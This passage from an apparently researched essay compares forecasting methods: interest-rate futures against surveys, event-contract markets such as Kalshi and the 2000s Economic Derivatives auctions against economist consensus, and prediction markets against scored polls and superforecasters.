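$$\text{futures} - \text{actual} = (\text{futures} - \text{survey}) + (\text{survey} - \text{actual})$$

The first bracket estimates the premium, and the second is the forecasters' mistake. For six-month futures from 1990 to 2021, the average miss was 0.12 points, to which the premium contributed −0.01 and the mistake 0.13. For one-year swaps since 2001, the average miss was 0.18 points, with −0.06 from the premium and 0.24 from the mistake. These figures are smaller than Piazzesi and Swanson's because they are for the average rate over the whole period up to the horizon, while Piazzesi and Swanson's are for a single month at the end. The forecasters' mistakes also accounted for nearly all the variation in the misses over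 time.

### What the survey comparison can prove

This calculation works only if survey answers are honest averages of what people believe. Forecasters may instead copy the futures rate, in which case any premium would end up in the survey too and look like a forecasting error. Cieslak and Povala (2013) give several reasons to doubt this in *Expecting the Fed*, a preliminary draft. If a large premium had distorted the survey, a statistical model without that premium should have forecast better, but none of the models they tried beat the survey in real time. Forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff had similar errors. A premium big enough to explain the errors would have to reach several percentage points on some of the safest short-term investments available.

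A second worry is that survey respondents report the most likely rate instead of the average of the possible rates. Suppose everyone sees a 90% chance that rates stay at 4% and a 10% chance of an emergency cut to 2.7%. The most likely rate is 4%, but the average is 3.87%. If the futures rate is 4%, it contains a premium of 0.13 points, but subtracting a survey answer of 4% makes the premium look like zero. A constant small risk of large cuts could therefore hide a premium about as big as the average miss that Schmeling and colleagues tried to explain. It could not so easily explain why the misses were concentrated in particular downturns.

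Forecasting tests also favour surprise over a stable risk premium as the explanation for the misses. If they reflected a stable premium, a correction estimated on past recessions should have kept improving forecasts. But when Diercks and Carl extended the test to 2018, Piazzesi and Swanson's correction did worse than unadjusted futures at every horizon from three to nine months. Steffensen (2020) reports in *Predicting the Fed* that the standard predictors of the premium do not forecast better than unadjusted futures. Diercks and Carl's own correction, which assumes a much smaller premium, lowered the six-month error only from 0.58 points to 0.56.

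The choice of correction can still change the implied probability greatly. In April 2018, unadjusted futures implied no chance of a fourth rate rise that year, Diercks and Carl's correction implied a 35% chance, and another Federal Reserve model implied 100%. The fourth rise came in December. On 20 December, unadjusted futures implied a 45% chance of a rise by the following June, Diercks and Carl's correction implied 70%, and the other model implied one certain rise and a 35% chance of a second. Rates did not rise by June, and the Federal Reserve began to cut them in July. Economists at the Chicago Fed nevertheless warn that ignoring the premium could misrepresent how tight investors think policy is.

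Schmeling and colleagues also show that the surprises came mostly from falls in interest rates. Six months ahead, futures traders correctly foresaw a rise in 47% of months and a fall in 30%. They missed a fall in 18% of months and a rise in only 4%. Even when they had the direction right, they underestimated the size of a fall by at least a quarter of a point 36% of the time, against 4% for rises. After the stock market dropped 10% in a month, the six-month futures error was about 0.26 points larger than usual, but stock market gains did not predict errors. Traders apparently underestimated how strongly the Federal Reserve would respond to financial distress. Rates also tended to end up lower than expected when forecasters disagreed widely.

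Most of the average error comes from the slumps that began in 2001, 2008 and 2020, so three decades of data provide only a few independent tests. The difference between forecast errors for rate cuts and rises may not be permanent. Sastry (2022) finds that markets underestimate how much the Federal Reserve loosens after bad news and tightens after good news. At the end of 2021, just after Schmeling and colleagues' data stop, futures and policymakers' projections both pointed to a rate below 1% a year later, but it was above 4% by then.

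Overall, the evidence suggests that unadjusted futures are a reasonable measure of what traders expect the Federal Reserve to do over the next few months, and that those expectations can be badly wrong in a crisis. Futures prices in some other markets are a poorer guide to expectations. Alquist and Kilian, in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (2010), found that oil futures tended to forecast the oil price less accurately than assuming it would not change. A refinery with oil in its tanks can keep running through a shortage, so buyers who fear one will pay extra to have oil now. If oil costs $80 today and $74 for delivery in a year, the gap may reflect the value of having oil on hand, even if nobody expects the price to fall. The Federal Reserve, in contrast, meets on announced dates, usually changes rates in quarter-point steps and hints at its decisions in advance.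 According to Karagedikli's *Policy, News, and Noise*, those decisions have rarely surprised markets in recent years, except during periods of drastic cuts.

### Why survey forecasts lag

Professional forecasters revise less often than the news would justify. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) shows that they leave their inflation forecasts alone for long stretches and then change them by a lot. Since different forecasters revise at different times, the average forecast moves gradually.

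Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) devised a test for this, in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. Let $F_t$ be this quarter's consensus forecast of inflation over some future period, $F_{t-1}$ last quarter's consensus forecast for the same period, and $x$ the inflation rate that eventually occurs. They estimated

$$x - F_t = c + \beta\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{error}$$

If the consensus used all available information, the latest revision would not help predict the coming miss, and $\beta$ would be zero. A positive $\beta$ means that the consensus moved in the right direction but not far enough. For US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the estimate of $\beta$ was 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. If the consensus rises from 2.0% to 2.4%, inflation should on average come in 1.23 × 0.4 ≈ 0.5 points above the new forecast, at about 2.9%.

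The coefficient also measures how slowly forecasters absorb news. Suppose the consensus is a mixture of the best possible forecast, $E_t$, and the previous consensus:

$$F_t = (1-\lambda)E_t + \lambda F_{t-1}$$

Rearranging gives $E_t - F_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}(F_t - F_{t-1})$, so $\beta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. A $\beta$ of 1.23 means that $\lambda$ is 0.55, so the consensus gives 45% of its weight to new information and 55% to the old forecast. The average forecaster may fully update only every six or seven months, or everyone may update constantly but sensibly discount noisy data. The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, $\lambda$ could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

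Correcting forecasts for this sluggishness improves them only slightly, because most forecast error comes from things that nobody knew at the time. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that the correction would have reduced the mean squared error of consensus forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

Concern for reputation would produce the same statistical pattern. As Diercks and Munir point out, clients who plan investments around a forecast dislike frequent changes to it. Forecasters also have reason to stay close to one another, because an error is easier to excuse when everyone else made it too. Suppose the last consensus was 4% and all forty respondents now privately expect 3%, but each reports 3.5% to avoid standing out. The new consensus is 3.5%, although nobody believes it. If rates do fall to 3%, the consensus will have fallen by half a point and still been half a point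 too high, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation is the main cause, because they found similar results for consumers and for inflation expectations taken from financial markets, and neither group has clients to reassure. The American survey they used is also anonymous. Reputation may matter more in the Blue Chip survey, which names its respondents and supplies the forecasts used in most of the interest rate studies.

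Slow updating cannot fully explain why forecasters missed rate cuts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters updated faster a few quarters into a recession, and very quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But in a similar test on interest rate expectations, Schmeling and colleagues found no lag ahead of rate rises and a significant one ahead of cuts. Forecasters probably saw that the economy was in trouble but underestimated how far the Federal Reserve would go in response.

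According to *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations*, forecasts of short-term interest rates respond too little to news and forecasts of long-term rates respond too much. The paper's explanation is that forecasters assume the same average persistence for related series, so they treat changes in short-term rates as more temporary than they are and changes in the premium on long-term bonds as more lasting than they are.

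### Four decades of the same error

The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from nearly 16% in September 1981 to about 0.5% in August 2020. For most of that time, survey respondents forecast that rates would level off or rise. Bond prices implied much the same. If a one-year bond yields 3% and a two-year bond 3.5%, the yields imply a one-year rate of about 4% a year from now, and rates calculated this way were usually higher than the rates that followed. A premium for holding longer bonds could explain the difference, but survey forecasts contain no such premium and were also too high.

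Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson argue in *Learning about the Long Run* (2024) that competent forecasters could have made errors in one direction for so long without being stubborn. They doubt that inattention is the reason, since professionals follow interest rates constantly and know today's rate. But forecasters don't know how the rate behaves over decades, in particular how much of any change is permanent. A statistician can learn a lot about monthly ups and downs from forty years of data, but those years contain very few examples of a long-run shift.

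Suppose the underlying level of rates has been stable, so a sensible forecaster treats one fifth of each surprise as permanent and the rest as temporary. The level then begins to fall by 0.2 points a year. In the first year the forecast is 0.2 points too high, and the forecaster lowers it by only 0.04. In the second year it is 0.36 points too high. The error reaches about 0.9 points after ten years and approaches one point if the fall continues. The forecaster revises downward every year, but the forecast is still too high each time, which is the pattern Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression detects. Faster updating would have reduced these errors but made forecasts worse in the earlier period, when changes in rates were temporary.

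Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson modelled forecasters who start with a belief about the long run and update it by the rules of probability. For interest rates from about 1980 to 2019, their model reproduced the main errors found in surveys: forecasts that were too high on average, misses that persisted from one period to the next, and revisions that predicted misses. It also accounted for why bond yields failed to predict later rates, without assuming a risk premium that changes over time. The result depends on what forecasters believed at the start, which nobody can observe, so it shows that rational learning could have caused the errors but not how much it contributed.

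Traders and survey respondents learn from the same history, so their forecasts can share errors. Cieslak and Povala found that survey forecasts of the federal funds rate matched futures almost one for one, and that both predicted poorly beyond very short horizons. Agreement between the two was therefore weak evidence that either was right. The same caution applies to long-term bond yields as evidence about transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly raise economic growth or threaten human survival, because investors have no past example to learn from. Shared errors also occur where nothing is traded. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson applied their model to economic growth forecasts from 1976 to 2019 by the Congressional Budget Office, the US legislature's budget agency, and found that slow learning about the long run could explain those errors too.

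## Economic data releases: event contracts against the consensus

Traders and economists tend to make the same mistakes when forecasting inflation and interest rates a year or more ahead. It is much easier to forecast the next official figure a few days before it is published. News agencies poll economists before each major release, and headlines compare the outcome with that consensus. Event contracts have provided an alternative forecast twice, first in auctions that two banks ran in the 2000s and now on Kalshi.

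### The Economic Derivatives auctions

In October 2002 Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began auctioning options on US economic data under the name Economic Derivatives. Traders could bet that a figure would land above or below any of 10 to 20 thresholds, or between two neighbouring ones. The auctions mainly covered non-farm payrolls, the monthly change in the number of jobs outside farming. They also covered retail sales, weekly new claims for unemployment benefit and an index of manufacturing activity compiled by the Institute for Supply Management (ISM).

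An auction usually lasted an hour on the morning of the release and worked like racetrack betting. If traders stake $60 on payrolls rising by less than 100,000 and $40 on a larger rise, the winners share the $100, so a one-dollar payout costs 60 cents for a bet on the smaller rise and 40 cents for a bet on the larger one. These prices can serve as probabilities. Traders also don't need to find someone who wants the exact opposite bet, which helps when there are few traders.

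Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2005), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, compared these prices with a survey of about 30 professional economists for 153 releases between October 2002 and April 2005. They used the mean of each auction's distribution as the market's forecast. On 12 May 2005, for example, the auction implied that retail sales excluding cars had risen by 0.72% in April, while the survey average was 0.5%. The official figure, published later that day, was 1.07%. Auction prices had implied about a 22% chance of a figure at least that high.

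The table shows the average size of the misses, converted back into the units of each series.

| Release | Number | Auction | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-farm payrolls (jobs) | 33 | 83,600 | 85,900 |
| ISM index (points) | 30 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Retail sales excluding cars (percentage points) | 26 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| New unemployment claims | 64 | 11,900 | 12,300 |

The auction forecasts were closer than the consensus to the released figures in all four series, but their advantage over all 153 releases was only about 5% of the typical error, too small to rule out chance.

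A different test favoured the auctions more clearly. Gürkaynak and Wolfers estimated

$$\text{outcome} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{auction forecast} + \gamma \times \text{survey forecast} + \text{error}$$

If the survey adds nothing to the auction forecast, $\beta$ should be about 1 and $\gamma$ about 0. The estimates were 1.25 and −0.24, each with a standard error of about 0.3. The two forecasts were usually so close that choosing between them hardly mattered, but when they differed, the outcome tended to be closer to the auction forecast. Stock and bond prices also reacted to the gap between the published figure and the auction forecast. After accounting for that gap, the gap between the published figure and the survey forecast explained little more of the price reactions.

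Some of this advantage came from timing, because the economists had answered up to a week before the auction. Gürkaynak and Wolfers added the week's changes in share prices and bond yields to the equation to allow for the news in between, and the result barely changed. But those two measures are a crude summary of a week's news about, say, retail sales. In three of the four series, the survey also made errors that public information could have predicted. The auctions made such errors only for unemployment claims, which had the fewest traders.

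### Well-calibrated prices, and a shared error about jobs

The auction prices were good probabilities as well as good forecasts. Gürkaynak and Wolfers grouped 2,235 options by price and found no significant gap between price and payout frequency in any group. Options priced around 30 cents, for example, paid out about 30% of the time. Traders also judged their uncertainty about payrolls well. Their prices implied a typical miss of 96,000 jobs, and the actual figure was 101,000. They were worse at telling which months would be hard to forecast, since misses were no larger when prices implied a wider distribution.

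Risk premiums could distort these prices only slightly, because a single data release hardly changes anyone's wealth. A payroll figure one standard deviation above expectations raised share prices by about 0.37% within half an hour, and the other three releases moved them less. Gürkaynak and Wolfers calculated that even if investors' risk aversion were at the high end of what economists consider plausible, the premium would lower the payroll forecast by only about 1,600 jobs.

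The auctions' lead over the consensus nearly disappeared with more months of payroll data. *Economic derivatives* (Gadanecz, Moessner and Upper, 2007) compared the payroll auctions with the Bloomberg consensus from September 2002 to September 2006. Payrolls rose by an average of 92,000 a month on first publication, while the auctions had forecast an average of 124,000 and the consensus 123,500. Both were about 32,000 jobs too high, so averaging the two would not have reduced the error. A risk premium probably didn't cause it, since that would have pushed the auction forecast down and could not have affected the survey.

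The payroll figures may have been part of the problem, because the government revises them for months after first publishing them. Lanne (2009), in *Properties of Market-Based and Survey Macroeconomic Forecasts for Different Data Releases*, found that both the auction and the survey forecasts were biased when scored against the first published figure. Against later revisions, both were unbiased, about equally accurate, and had smaller errors. Traders and economists apparently had a better idea of what was happening to jobs than of what the first report would say. Lanne concludes that traders failed to forecast the first report's flaws, even though they had a financial reason to, since the options paid out on that report.

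The auctions moved to the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 2005, where an average payroll auction was worth about $9 million, tiny by the standards of bond futures. Gadanecz and colleagues pointed to a shortage of hedgers. On the days of the jobs report, payroll surprises explained less than half of the movement in bond yields and swap rates and about 1% of the movement in share prices, so payroll options were poor insurance for people who owned bonds or shares. Without customers willing to lose a little on average for protection, well-informed traders could only trade with one another, and Gadanecz and colleagues warned that trading might dry up whenever they agreed. The market later closed.

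### From a ladder of contracts to a distribution

Kalshi revived the idea in 2021 with contracts that trade continuously. It lists several contracts on each figure, each with a different threshold. In July 2025, for example, its contracts on the Federal Reserve's December interest rate were priced at 40 cents for "above 4%" and 22 cents for "above 4.25%". The thresholds refer to the top of the Federal Reserve's target range, which was then 4.5%, so the prices implied a 22% chance of no cut by December, an 18% chance of a single quarter-point cut and a 60% chance of two or more. The Federal Reserve went on to cut three times.

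Federal funds futures give only the average of the possible rate changes. For the September 2025 meeting, the futures price implied a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut if no change was the only alternative, which is an expected cut of 0.19 percentage points. But a 55% chance of a quarter-point cut, a 10% chance of a half-point cut and a 35% chance of no change give the same average. Kalshi's prices showed that traders put some weight on larger cuts.

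Building the distribution is harder at the ends of the ladder, where trading is thin. If "above 4.5%" last traded today at 6 cents and "above 4.75%" last traded a week ago at 8 cents, subtraction gives the band between them a probability of −2%. In their study of Kalshi, Diercks and colleagues avoid this by starting at the most likely outcome and working outwards, so that an old price far from the centre doesn't distort the rest. They also tried replacing the last traded price with the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer, but the forecasts got worse. In a thin market the highest bid may be 1 cent and the lowest offer 15, and the midpoint of 8 cents is a poor measure of anyone's beliefs. Prices also can't go below 1 cent, so even a nearly impossible outcome at the top of the ladder gets a 1% chance.

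### Kalshi's record since 2022

Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts on the day of each release with the Bloomberg consensus. For Federal Reserve decisions, they used the futures rate as the benchmark. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, and core inflation leaves out food and energy.

| Figure | Benchmark | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
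|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's policy rate | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi was more accurate than the consensus on headline inflation and about equal to it on core inflation and unemployment. The headline advantage is small in absolute terms. Official inflation rates are published in tenths of a point, so a gap of 0.018 points amounts to being one tenth closer in a little under one release in five. For Kalshi's median and mode, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, which is a lenient standard. The mean beat the consensus at the stricter 5% level, but only on root mean squared error. Diercks and colleagues made eighteen comparisons with Bloomberg, covering three Kalshi forecasts, two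 error measures and three series. Three passed the 10% test in Kalshi's favour, all on headline inflation, and about two would be expected to pass by luck alone.

Kalshi claims a larger advantage. Fortune (2026) reports that a Kalshi study of forecasts from February 2023 to mid-2025 found the platform's average error to be 40.1% lower than the consensus's. The figures from Diercks and colleagues imply that the error was 15% lower for the mean and 22% lower for the median, but no lower for core inflation.

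On the day before every Federal Reserve decision since 2022, the median and mode of Kalshi's distribution were exactly right. Diercks and colleagues count this as a significant improvement on futures, but the comparison favors the mode. The Federal Reserve moves in quarter-point steps, and the mode always falls on one of them, while a futures rate is an average. If the rate is 4% and traders give a 90% chance to no change and 10% to a quarter-point cut, the mode is 4% and the average is 3.975%. When the rate doesn't change, the mode has no error and the average misses by 0.025 points, although both come from the same beliefs. Kalshi's mean, which is directly comparable to a futures rate, had the same average error as futures and a slightly larger root mean squared error.

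Most of the difference between the two came from the Federal Reserve's September 2024 meeting. Traders were torn between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and Kalshi's prices favoured the half point that the Fed chose. This was a success, but it was a single close call that could easily have gone the other way.

About 150 days before a Federal Reserve decision, Kalshi's average error was very similar to that of the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations, which asks financial firms for the most likely path of interest rates. The survey appears about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices move all day. Before the July 2025 meeting, the implied chance of a cut rose to 25% after two Federal Reserve governors made speeches, then fell when the June jobs report was stronger than expected. No survey would have recorded either change. For several figures, including economic growth and unemployment,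 Kalshi offers the only market forecast.

### Overpriced long shots

A distribution with the wrong shape can still give a good point forecast. Diercks and colleagues checked the shape by finding where each outcome fell in the distribution implied by prices. If the probabilities are right, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Core inflation and interest rates passed this test. Headline inflation and unemployment were borderline, mostly because low figures came up more often than prices implied. Prices somewhat overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment, which is what a risk premium would produce.

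They also found that in 2025 Kalshi traders assigned much higher probabilities to inflation above 4% and to a shrinking economy than survey respondents did. Neither happened, but one year can't show whether the prices were too high. The prices could have reflected a risk premium or a difference of opinion between private traders and professional economists.

Stronger evidence shows that unlikely outcomes are overpriced on Kalshi in general. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, compared prices with payouts for 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025, on subjects from inflation to the Oscars. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached. But buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, after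 racetrack bettors who overpay for outsiders.

The losses are so large because a small error in probability is a large share of a small price. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its price is only 2 points off as a probability, but its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average. Traders on the other side pay 95 cents for a 97% chance of receiving a dollar and earn about 2% on average.

The bias was present in economic contracts too. For these, Bürgi and colleagues estimated a line that works out roughly as

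$$\text{average profit in cents} = -0.98 + 0.034 \times \text{price in cents}$$

A 10-cent contract therefore returned about 9.4 cents and a 90-cent contract about 92 cents. The slope is as steep as for Kalshi as a whole, though the intercept of −0.98 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Heavier trading did not remove the bias, which was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the least trading but about equally strong in the other four fifths. The bias seemed to weaken in 2025.

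Overpricing unlikely outcomes does limited damage to a forecast of the average. Suppose unusually high and unusually low inflation each have a true chance of 2%, and traders price each at 4 cents. The two errors cancel out in the mean, so the point forecast is still good. But the market's probability for each extreme is twice what it should be. Small probabilities on Kalshi need more correction than its record on point forecasts suggests.

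Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. The Economic Derivatives prices showed no such bias, probably because hedge funds and banks traded in those auctions, while Kalshi is open to anyone with a brokerage app. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and likewise found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". The firms that quote prices profit from those bets, and the profit covers their losses to better-informed traders. Overconfident bettors thus subsidize the market, which hedgers did not do in the 2000s.

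### Why data releases suit event contracts

A contract on next week's inflation figure settles within days, so traders lose almost no interest on their money and a risk premium has little time to matter. A government agency publishes the figure at a set hour, which leaves little to dispute at settlement. The same question returns every month, so traders learn from their mistakes and firms can live on many small profits. One-year inflation swaps also rely on an official source but take a year to settle, and contracts on AI milestones often lack all three advantages.

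The same conditions help economists, who also get a new figure to learn from every month. This may be why the contracts and the consensus have been so close in accuracy, so a narrow gap here does not show which would do better on a harder question. It also takes a lot of data to tell two similarly accurate sources apart, and Kalshi's contracts on annual inflation, which began in November 2022, had covered fewer than forty releases by the end of 2025.

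## Political events: prediction markets against scored polls of forecasters

Kalshi's traders and the economists in Bloomberg's survey are different people who have different information and forecast at different times. When the two groups are about equally accurate, nobody can tell whether trading improved the forecasts or the traders knew as much as the economists. To measure the effect of the forecasting method, researchers have to give the same questions to similar people and change only how they answer.

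Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a team based at the University of Pennsylvania, compared prediction markets with prediction polls in the geopolitical tournament that produced the first superforecasters. In prediction polls, people state probabilities, receive accuracy scores and have their answers combined by formula. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist on the team, says that in theory markets should "always win", because nothing pools a crowd's knowledge more efficiently.

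### Random assignment to a market or a poll

The first experiment appears in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017). The organisers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll to forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market participants traded contracts with one another for play money. Poll participants gave probabilities, either alone or in teams whose members could share information. The organisers ranked market participants by earnings and poll participants by Brier score.

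When the researchers took a simple average of the poll answers, the market was more accurate in both seasons. When they used a formula to combine the team polls, the polls were more accurate than the market. Pavel Atanasov says in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the reduction in error was 10–20%.

Polls had their biggest advantage over markets early in long-running questions. A trader who buys a contract months before it settles ties up money, even if only play money, that could earn a quicker profit elsewhere. The polls scored people on every day a question was open, so an accurate early forecast counted as much as an accurate late one.

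### How the formula works

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the version that the project used in its final season. For ordinary teams, the formula used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question. It gave more weight to people with good past scores, and some extra weight to those who updated often, spent longer on the site or did well in tests of intelligence and political knowledge. The most accurate forecaster counted for about 16 times as much as the median one. The last step moved the weighted average $\bar{p}$ away from 50%:

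$$\hat{p} = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,a}}{\bar{p}^{\,a} + (1-\bar{p})^{a}}$$

The forecast stays the same if $a$ is 1 and becomes more extreme if $a$ is above 1. The researchers set $a$ at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters. They chose these values using earlier seasons, so the formula was not fitted to the outcomes it was tested on.

Suppose four people forecast whether a government will fall by June. One said 30% two months ago and hasn't updated since. The others said 60%, 70% and 80% this week, and the person who said 80% has the best record and gets three times the weight of each of the other two. The simple average of all four is 60%. The formula drops the old forecast and takes a weighted average of the rest, (0.60 + 0.70 + 3 × 0.80) / 5 = 0.74, and its last step raises this to 0.83. If the government falls, the formula's squared error is 0.03, compared with 0.16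 for the simple average. If it survives, the errors are nearly 0.7 and 0.36, so the formula helps only if the crowd is usually on the right side of 50%.

The last step makes sense because each person usually knows only part of the evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with all three pieces would multiply three odds of 7 to 3 to get 343 to 27, or 93%, while the average of the three forecasts is 70%. But if all three had read the same news story, 70% would be right and a more extreme forecast would be overconfident. Researchers can't directly observe how much information forecasters share, so they have to estimate $a$ from questions that have already been settled.

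Blue Chip and Bloomberg don't make these corrections, so a forecast that a respondent hasn't reconsidered for months counts as much as one revised yesterday.

### The same crowds in both systems

The market in the first experiment had a weakness. Traders could buy only if someone else wanted to sell, and on obscure questions there were few offers. In the third season the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people either to this kind of market or to one with an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and sets its price by the rule

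$$\text{price of yes} = \$100 \times \frac{e^{q_{yes}/b}}{e^{q_{yes}/b} + e^{q_{no}/b}}$$

Here $q_{yes}$ and $q_{no}$ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and $b$ controls how far each purchase moves the price. The project set $b$ at 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market moved the price from $50 to $59.87.

Across 147 questions, the market with the automated trader had a Brier score of 0.211, against 0.245 for the ordinary one. (These are the doubled scores that some tournaments use, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5.) The difference tended to be larger on questions with few traders and early in a question's life, which is also where the polls did best. Some of the polls' original lead therefore came from the market's poor design.

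For the final season, the project used the better market and ran each system twice, once with about 400 ordinary forecasters and once with superforecasters (122 in the market and 139 in the poll). The table gives Brier scores for the same 136 questions.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Team poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

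A forecaster who always gave 68% to the outcome that then happened would score 0.203, and one who always gave 72% would score 0.156. Choosing better forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, far more than chance would explain, while choosing a poll with the formula over a market improved it by 0.015, which could easily be luck. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' answers beat the best formula applied to a crowd three times as large.

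Superforecasters' whole advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, as they were no better calibrated than the others. Their market was a little underconfident. When the researchers pushed its prices away from 50% with the same formula and $a$ = 1.32, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which removed most of the gap with the poll. Users may therefore be able to correct a market's remaining disadvantage after the fact. Kalshi's overpriced long shots are an error in the same direction, although their cause is probably different.

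The tie between markets and polls is less certain for superforecasters than for ordinary forecasters, because the organisers did not assign superforecasters at random. Of the 107 who returned from the previous season, 85 chose to stay in the poll. Atanasov and colleagues think this self-selection may have helped the poll slightly but doubt that it changed the result.

### Selection, incentives and updating

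To become superforecasters, participants had to finish a season in the top 2% of their group, by Brier score in a poll or by earnings in a market. A season lasted about nine months and had 85 to 147 questions that were eventually settled. Those who qualified joined other superforecasters the next season and could attend workshops. Training and contact with other superforecasters may explain some of their later success, but can't easily explain all of it, since the superforecasters in the market worked alone and still beat the ordinary market by 20%.

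Polls ranked forecasters more reliably than markets did. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. A forecaster at the 90th percentile would on average fall to about the 65th a season later in a poll and the 58th in a market, where one lucky bet can give a trader a high rank for the season. The difference mattered less at the very top, where the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters after the project moved both into superforecaster polls.

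A small crowd can forecast well if its members are skilled and work hard. Two teams of superforecasters, about 25 people in all, had an average score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for all ten teams. These forecasters answered more than 70% of the available questions and forecast each one more than five times, which few busy experts would do.

The tournament provides little evidence about the value of money as an incentive. Participants received gift certificates worth $150 to $350 a season for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and competed for rank and an invitation to become superforecasters. Atanasov noted in Scientific American that real stakes and thousands of traders might have improved the market. There is some evidence that these aren't essential. Servan-Schreiber (2026) reports in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* that a play-money market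 matched the two large betting platforms over 1,141 questions, but this is a company's assessment of its own product.

Good forecasters tended to revise their forecasts often and in small steps, according to Atanasov. People who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than people who rated themselves modestly. That is a problem for markets, because traders decide how much to bet based on how much more they think they know than everyone else. A poll can measure skill directly, and Atanasov says a record of about twenty questions is enough to start giving better forecasters more weight.

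Twenty questions take much longer to settle if they are about the distant future. The median question in the tournament lasted 82 days, and most were about politics and international affairs, with some on economics and public health. No one can identify the best forecasters of events in 2040 this way. Organisers can only choose people who did well on short-term questions and hope that the skill carries over. Superforecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. Atanasov and colleagues leave open whether elite crowds would do as well on long-term trends or rare events.

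### Superforecasters against experts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by 30%. This claim mixes up the effects of people and methods, a problem the experiments were designed to avoid. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) explains that the analysts traded in a market, while the researchers combined the amateurs' answers with a formula known to produce better results. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant.

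Few other studies compare the two groups. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviews all those its writers could find. In the study it rates best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. IFP also describes a project with 217 questions on infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best.

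Good general forecasters can also lack information that others have. US officials warned from December 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, but users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Superforecasters are a small, selected group and might have done better than Metaculus users, but they too rely on public sources.

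### Superforecasters against Polymarket

Karvetski's more recent *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money market and Kalshi's main rival, on 25 meetings of the US, euro area, British and Japanese central banks. Both gave probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut its interest rate. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better). Averaged by meeting, so that long-running questions didn't count for more, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126.

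Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since forecasts on neighbouring days are nearly the same and only 25 decisions settled them. The two sides were also not independent, because superforecasters could see Polymarket's prices at any time.

Aaron Brown, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, calculated that the best mixture of the two forecasts was 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket. The mixture beat both, so Polymarket's prices contained information that the superforecasters had missed. But Brown calculated the weights after the outcomes were known, and the best weights for inflation forecasts changed a great deal from one period to another. Brown's weights also come from interest rate decisions, so they may not suit elections or wars.

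Brown found that both sources were underconfident. Events that they rated below 20% almost never happened, and events above 80% almost always did. Moving their forecasts towards 0 and 100%, as the tournament's formula does, would probably have improved both scores. Good Judgment attributes some of its forecasters' success to their confidence. *Not So Fast* (2026), from Good Judgment, gives the example of the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, when superforecasters held at 100% for a cut and the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut, which gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0, but a forecast of 92% for a cut and 8% for no change would have scored only about 0.01. Had there been no cut, the superforecasters' 100% would have scored 2, the worst possible.

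### AI systems as forecasters

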